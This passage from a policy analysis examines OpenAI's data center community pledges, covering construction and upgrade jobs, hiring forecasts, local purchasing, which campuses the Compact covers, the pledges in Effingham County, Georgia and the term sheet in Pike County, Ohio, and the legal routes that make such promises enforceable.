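Construction employs far more people than operation. JLARC estimated that Virginia had 59,000 construction-related jobs a year, about four times the operating figure. But the work on each project is temporary. In a September brief, George Mason University (2026) estimated that one building takes about 12 to 18 months to construct, after which the jobs move elsewhere. A campus with eight buildings can keep crews busy for longer by starting the buildings one after another, but the work still ends when the last one is finished.

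### Whether hardware upgrades sustain local work

According to Sataua, OpenAI argues in the blueprint that recurring hardware upgrades can keep skilled workers and local suppliers in demand. If upgrades did this on a large scale, construction-type jobs would return every few years, and the illustrative case's figure of 500 permanent jobs would understate the benefit.

OpenAI's 2024 paper weakens this argument. In it, OpenAI calculated the benefits of construction from spending on buildings and excluded computers, networking equipment and software. This was sensible, since the host county doesn't make AI chips. But an upgrade consists mostly of buying that equipment, so by the paper's method most of the money would create no local jobs.

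When a campus upgrades its chips, the local work is removing old machines and installing new ones. By the paper's ratio of chips to power, a one-gigawatt campus would have roughly 400,000 chips, which would fill about 5,600 racks of 72. If replacing and testing each rack takes ten worker-days, a full upgrade needs about 56,000 worker-days, or 220 workers for a year. Spread over a five-year cycle, that is about 45 full-time jobs. New chips may also need new cooling and wiring, which could multiply the work several times, but the total would still be in the hundreds, far below the thousands who built the campus.

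Northern Virginia offers better support for OpenAI's claim of steady work. George Mason University's 2022 study found that specialized contractors there were continuously employed, both on new data centers and on expansions of existing ones. An electrician in Loudoun County can make a career of this work without moving because the county has a dense cluster of data centers and construction has continued for years. In a rural county with a single campus, crews would probably arrive for each upgrade and then leave for the next site. The steady work that OpenAI describes depends more on continued construction across a region than on upgrades at any one campus.

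### Hiring forecasts and training

Deutscher reports that OpenAI has promised to publish information about the jobs it expects at each of its campuses so that unions and training providers can prepare residents. The blueprint's proposal on hiring forecasts would extend this idea to other developers.

The forecast has to come early to be useful. An electrical apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, while a data center building takes at most 18 months to build. If a union learns about a campus when construction starts, its new apprentices will qualify after the work is over. A forecast is more useful for permanent jobs, because a community college can train a technician in two years or less and the job will still exist. A forecast could also help a union plan for a whole region. In Virginia, demand from data centers has helped expand an electrical workers' apprenticeship program from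 about 300 places to 500, and its members move from project to project within the state.

A forecast should separate permanent jobs from temporary ones and say how many workers will come from elsewhere. JLARC found that a Virginia site can employ up to 1,500 people during construction. The companies behind the Port Washington campus expect more than 4,000 construction jobs, equal to a third of the city's population. Workers who move to the area need housing. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reports that data center construction has spurred a housing crisis in Abilene and that some residents are wondering when the benefits will come. If a city had an accurate estimate of the peak workforce, it could require temporary housing before issuing building permits.

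Forecasts also don't show who will pay for the training. New Mexico is spending more than $3 million to support 95 hires at Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Santa Teresa, according to D'Ammassa (2026), in *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa*. That is about $32,000 per hire, and D'Ammassa asks whether local residents are getting the jobs. Santa Teresa is next to El Paso, Texas, so New Mexico could easily end up paying to train workers who live in Texas. A state can address this by making the money conditional on hiring its residents.

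Virginia took a broader approach when it recruited Amazon. Goetzel notes that the state used the deal to win funding for schools, community colleges and a new Virginia Tech campus, and that other employers can use the graduates' skills too. This is a safer investment than training people for one compute campus, especially one that will need only a few hundred workers.

### Early notice for local suppliers

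A purchasing plan could help a local business more than a general promise to buy locally. A small electrical or concrete firm may need months to hire staff, arrange insurance and obtain the bond that a large contract requires. If it hears about the contract only when bidding opens, a national competitor will already be prepared. The plan should list each contract's type of work, approximate size and expected date. Developers could also divide large contracts into parts that a small firm can handle.

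The word "local" also needs a definition. JLARC concluded that most construction spending on Virginia's data centers probably stayed in the state, because much of it went to Virginia-based businesses. But a county could host a campus and see most of the contracts go to firms a hundred miles away. If a county wants to make purchasing a measurable commitment in a tax agreement, it should set a target for spending with firms in the county and nearby, and exclude servers from the total. Otherwise, a developer could buy $30 billion of equipment through a sales office in the state capital and report nearly all of its spending as local.

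## Which campuses the promises cover and who can enforce them

A county that writes a purchasing target into a tax agreement can go to court if the developer misses it. The Compact, by contrast, is a public statement by one company, so residents who want to rely on it need to know whether it applies to the campus near them and whether anyone could enforce it.

### What "owns and operates" leaves out

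The Compact applies only to future US campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. This excludes most of the large sites OpenAI uses or plans to use, because another company owns the buildings, runs the servers or does both. OpenAI promises more in the Compact than it did in its January pledge, but for fewer places, since the pledge promised a local plan for every Stargate site.

| Campus | Who builds, owns or runs it | Status | Within the Compact's wording? |
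|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe built it for Oracle and OpenAI; it runs on Oracle's cloud | Partly open, with construction continuing this summer | No |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital is building it for Oracle and OpenAI | Under construction | No |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage is developing it with Oracle | In development | No |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | Part of OpenAI's partnership with Oracle | In development | No |
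| Effingham County, Georgia (Project Camellia) | OpenAI plans to build it | Planned, with first power in 2028 | Probably |
| Pike County, Ohio (PORTS-Pike) | SB Energy will build, own and operate it; OpenAI will lease most of it | Officials broke ground in March; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 | No |

A data center can be important to OpenAI even if OpenAI doesn't own it. For example, OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model in Abilene, at a site that runs on Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. OpenAI also rents computing power from cloud companies, and Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* (2025) lists those deals alongside the purpose-built campuses. None of the accounts of the Compact's scope mention a duty to the neighbors of data centers that OpenAI rents.

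The Georgia campus is the only one of the six that plausibly qualifies. Lannigan (2026), in *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*, reports that OpenAI plans to build the 1,400-acre site itself, which suggests that it will also own the campus. But OpenAI announced the project in July, more than three months before the Compact. The promises cover the Effingham County campus if "future" means not yet open, but not if it means not yet announced when the Compact came out. OpenAI's plan for a Georgia Community Compact doesn't show that the campus qualifies, because OpenAI also plans one for Ohio, where SB Energy will own the campus.

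Pike County is the most important campus that the promises exclude. OpenAI has contracted for about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment there, not counting power for cooling, which is at least two and a half times the size of the Georgia campus. SB Energy will "build, own, and operate" the site under a 20-year lease, and OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available.

OpenAI probably did not lease the site to escape its own promises, because that payment schedule is an ordinary commercial reason to lease and OpenAI signed the lease before it published the Compact. Still, the Compact's wording would let OpenAI, or a rival that copied it, avoid the promises at a new site by leasing the site.

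OpenAI could close much of this gap through its leases. A tenant usually can't replace a landlord's noisy fans, but it can refuse to sign until the landlord agrees to a noise limit. OpenAI is a large enough customer to ask for one. Its partnership with Oracle is worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank unveil 5 new Stargate AI data center sites*.

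The kind of law the blueprint proposes would bind the developer at all six sites, whoever owned them, but it would help some sites more than others. A state could require water and electricity reports for Abilene as soon as the law took effect. A financial assurance rule would help most where the developer and the utility haven't yet signed a contract. Limits on NDAs would come too late for Saline Township, where construction has begun.

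### Effingham County: a pledge and two grants

Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has pledged $80 million in community benefits to Effingham County over the project's lifetime, on top of its taxes. The money could go to schools, health care, housing and public safety, among other purposes. OpenAI has also offered college and technical school students across Georgia up to $71 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool.

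OpenAI is spending $4.8 million on free breakfast and lunch for the county's 14,000 students during the current school year, according to Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Will Pay $4.8M for Effingham School Meals* (2026). Another $2 million will help build trails at a new park, according to Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Gives $2 Million for Effingham County's Atlas Park* (2026). The two grants total $6.8 million, or 8.5% of the pledge.

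The $80 million pledge is too small to pay for school meals throughout the campus's life. Repeating the grant every year of OpenAI's 25-year power contract would cost $120 million. Spread evenly over those 25 years, the pledge provides $3.2 million a year, which is less than a year of meals costs and leaves nothing for the other purposes.

The grants also have a different legal status from the rest of the pledge. Once the schools have the money, OpenAI normally can't take it back. A promise of a future gift is usually unenforceable, because the recipient gives nothing in return. Courts sometimes make an exception when someone has reasonably relied on the promise, for example if the school district hired kitchen staff for a second year because OpenAI had said it would fund the meals. Otherwise, OpenAI legally owes the remaining $73 million or so only if it commits to it in a contract.

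OpenAI's clearest contractual obligation in Georgia is to Georgia Power, which can enforce the promised 1,000-megawatt cut in demand because it is part of their agreement. Ordinary property tax doesn't depend on a promise, since the county can place a lien on the campus if OpenAI fails to pay. The tax may also be worth much more than the gifts. County leaders told Lannigan that the project could let them eliminate the county's property tax on primary residences. The terms of any tax break therefore matter more to residents than the size of the next grant.

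Officials disagree about how much to trust the company. Brandt Herndon, who heads the county's industrial development authority, told Data Centre Magazine he was confident that OpenAI would be "an engaged community partner". County commissioner Roger Burdette wanted clearer assurances about noise and safety before supporting the site plan, and the commission postponed its vote to November 17, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026).

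Many residents objected to the process. OpenAI announced the campus on July 22 and held an open house the next day. Coastal Courier's *Open AI comes to Effingham* (2026) reports that people there felt blindsided and asked why there had been no public meetings or votes beforehand. One reason is probably that the site, in an industrial park, was already zoned for industry, so the developer didn't need the rezoning that usually brings the first hearing.

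Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in an interview for Effingham Herald's *OpenAI CFO* (2026) that "trust is earned over long periods of time" and would depend on whether the company followed through. At a forum in the county, however, state regulators and environmental advocates called for stronger data center rules, according to Effingham Herald's *Georgia Data Center Regulations Sought as OpenAI Project Advances* (2026). Two members of the state utility commission, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, sat on the panel.

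### Pike County: billions of dollars in a draft

In Ohio, OpenAI has pledged $40 million to a community grant fund, the same amount SB Energy had already committed. The two companies have committed $6 million to childcare, which families named as a priority, according to Sataua. OpenAI advertises more than $160 million in benefits, but $84 million of that is Codex credits for college students across the state. Without the credits, the two companies' pledges come to $80 million, the same as in Effingham County for a much larger campus.

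Pike County is negotiating for far more in a separate agreement with SB Energy. On November 18, its commissioners approved a term sheet, a summary of the main points that still have to be turned into a contract. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that the term sheet isn't binding and that the county's lawyer told the meeting, "There won't be any money until we sign the definitive agreement."

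The term sheet, published by Pike County (2026), has three large parts:

- SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion to local governments and schools in place of property tax. In exchange, each building would be exempt from that tax for 15 years.
- It would pay another $300 million in three installments, when it closed the construction financing for the first, third and fifth buildings. This depends on a new port authority exempting construction materials from sales tax.
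- It would guarantee $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion over 15 years to make up for local sales tax, on conditions that SB Energy is still discussing with the state.

These totals assume 17 buildings, and much of the money depends on how many SB Energy finishes. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely from existing power infrastructure. Anything beyond that requires new power plants and transmission lines, which will cost about $37 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). The project could therefore realistically stall after the first phase.

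At roughly 500 megawatts per building, 800 megawatts would fill about two buildings. If construction ended there, and SB Energy met every other condition, the payments would be:

| Payment | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Early payments in place of property tax | Fixed, whether or not any building operates | $120 million |
| Annual payments in place of property tax | 2 buildings × $5.41 million × 15 years | $162 million |
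| Construction installments | First building only | $100 million |
| Sales tax guarantee | 2 buildings × $5.88 million to $8.82 million × 15 years | $176 million to $265 million |
| Total | | About $560 million to $650 million |

That is about a sixth of the advertised package. Tying payments to the number of buildings is fair, since a smaller campus brings fewer trucks and less noise. But the county should plan its budget around the first two buildings, not all 17. It also needs to know what the buildings are worth before it gives up the tax on them. At an effective rate of 1%, the ordinary property tax on a building worth more than $541 million would exceed the annual payment that replaces it.

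The term sheet includes a $6 million "Project Coordination Fund", which would reimburse local governments for costs the project causes them. It is separate from the $6 million for childcare.

The presiding commissioner promised to be "absolutely transparent", but Salley reports that the parties finished the document at 1:30 that morning and that the commissioners had never seen all of it together before the meeting where they approved it. They held a public session six days later, and about 100 people filled the room. WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) reports that the session included an overview of the talks and complaints from frustrated residents. The commissioners promised to put the comments on the public record. Because the term sheet isn't final, those comments could still change it.

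The county has less bargaining power than it did before the groundbreaking in March, but it still has some. SB Energy still wants the property tax exemption and has reason to settle before the first buildings appear on the tax rolls.

The final agreement may not bind OpenAI. The term sheet defines "the Company" as SB Energy together with its affiliates, tenants, operators and successors, and names OpenAI as the tenant. But a contract generally binds only those who sign it or take over its obligations. If OpenAI doesn't sign, the definition alone won't make it pay what SB Energy owes. The county could ask OpenAI to guarantee some of the payments, or at least require SB Energy's parent company to do so.

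### Five ways to make a promise binding

A promise about noise, jobs or money can become enforceable in several ways. The details vary by state, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Route | Who makes it | Who can usually enforce it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit condition | A local government, when it approves the project | That government; in some states, neighbors who suffer particular harm | Fines, a court order, or loss of the permit |
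| Development agreement | The developer and a local government | Either side | Payment, a court order, or loss of benefits the agreement grants |
| Community benefits agreement | The developer and community groups, sometimes with a local government | Those who signed | A court order, an arbitration award, or damages |
| Utility contract | The customer and the utility | The utility; the state commission through its own orders | Exit fees, collateral, or disconnection |
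| Statute | A legislature | A state agency or attorney general; residents only if the law allows it | Fines, court orders, or loss of a tax break |

Suppose a developer promises that its campus won't exceed 50 decibels at the nearest house at night, but the noise there reaches 58. If the promise appears only in a brochure, the neighbors can complain to the company. They may also be able to sue for nuisance, but they would have to prove that the noise is unreasonable, not just that it exceeds the promised limit. If the limit is a permit condition, the county only has to measure the sound to show a violation. Ohio's county zoning law also lets a neighboring owner who would suffer special damage ask a court to stop a violation.

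The court order matters more than the fine. At $1,000 a day, a year of violations would cost $365,000. Idling a one-gigawatt campus for half an hour would waste more than that, on the earlier assumption of about $800,000 an hour. An operator might reasonably decide to pay the fine. But it couldn't pay to avoid a court order to switch off the fans, so it would have good reason to install quieter ones.

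But the Supreme Court limits what governments can demand in return for a permit. A demand for land or money must relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportionate to them. A county could make a developer repair a road that its trucks will damage, but it would struggle to justify charging for school meals, because a data center doesn't increase the need for them. Local zoning can also have less force on federal land. In Pike County, WKKJ reports that only two of the 17 planned data centers are on the federal reservation.

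A development agreement can include the meals, because the developer accepts them voluntarily in exchange for something it wants, such as a tax break or a guarantee that the zoning won't change. But residents have to rely on their government to enforce the agreement, because courts usually presume that members of the public can't sue over a government's contract, even if they benefit from it. A Pike County parent probably couldn't sue SB Energy for missing a payment to the schools. A school district could if the agreement named it as a party or expressly gave it the right to sue, so districts should ask for this before anyone signs.

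Community groups that sign a benefits agreement can enforce it without waiting for officials to act. But they need to last as long as the campus does and find money for a lawyer. They may also struggle to prove a loss. If a developer promises 200 local hires and makes 120, it is hard to say how much the shortfall cost a neighborhood association. The agreement can solve this by setting a reasonable sum in advance. At $20,000 for each missing job, the developer would owe $1.6 million.

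A utility contract is often the strongest of these agreements, because the utility holds collateral and can disconnect the customer. But it covers only electricity, and residents usually have to take complaints to the state commission. In Pike County, OpenAI says SB Energy will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades the campus needs. Existing rules may already provide some protection there. If AEP Ohio delivers the power, its data center tariff will apply whether or not the Compact does.

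Only a statute can bind a company that hasn't signed an agreement. A statute can also cover existing campuses, within limits. A legislature can usually require a working data center to report its water use, but rewriting a signed power contract would face a serious legal challenge. Whether residents benefit from a statute depends partly on who can sue to enforce it. If only the attorney general can enforce a reporting law, a small town has to persuade a busy state office to pursue its missing water figures. A state could let the host county sue as well. Tax clawbacks help only where a developer has received a tax break.

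### A compact without an outside enforcer

The main criticism of the Compact as a legal instrument is that it has no outside enforcer. OpenAI wrote the promises, will report on its own progress and can change the terms. A state attorney general might be able to sue over a deliberately false public statement, but suing over a promise that the company made sincerely and later abandoned would be much harder. The independent audits planned for Georgia would improve the evidence, since residents wouldn't have to take OpenAI's word, but the auditors couldn't order the company to keep its promises.

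OpenAI largely concedes this point. According to EconoTimes, the company says voluntary promises need public rules like those in the blueprint. CBINEWS's *OpenAI给数据中心立规矩* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes a more modest aim, in which OpenAI wants only some of its practices to become law.

This is a good answer for electricity costs, which a company can't control by promise alone, and for rivals that would never sign a compact. It is weaker for OpenAI's own local promises, because no state is likely to pass a law requiring trails at Atlas Park or childcare in Pike County. New laws also take time, and the first power in both counties is due in 2028, so officials may have to approve much of the work before any legislature acts.

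OpenAI could let others enforce its local compacts by signing each one as a contract with the county, which wouldn't require new legislation. The contract could set a payment schedule for the grants and a fixed sum for each missed commitment, and give the school district the right to sue over its share. At leased campuses, the owner would have to sign too. In Effingham County, such a contract would let the county collect the unpaid part of the $80 million even if OpenAI's priorities changed.
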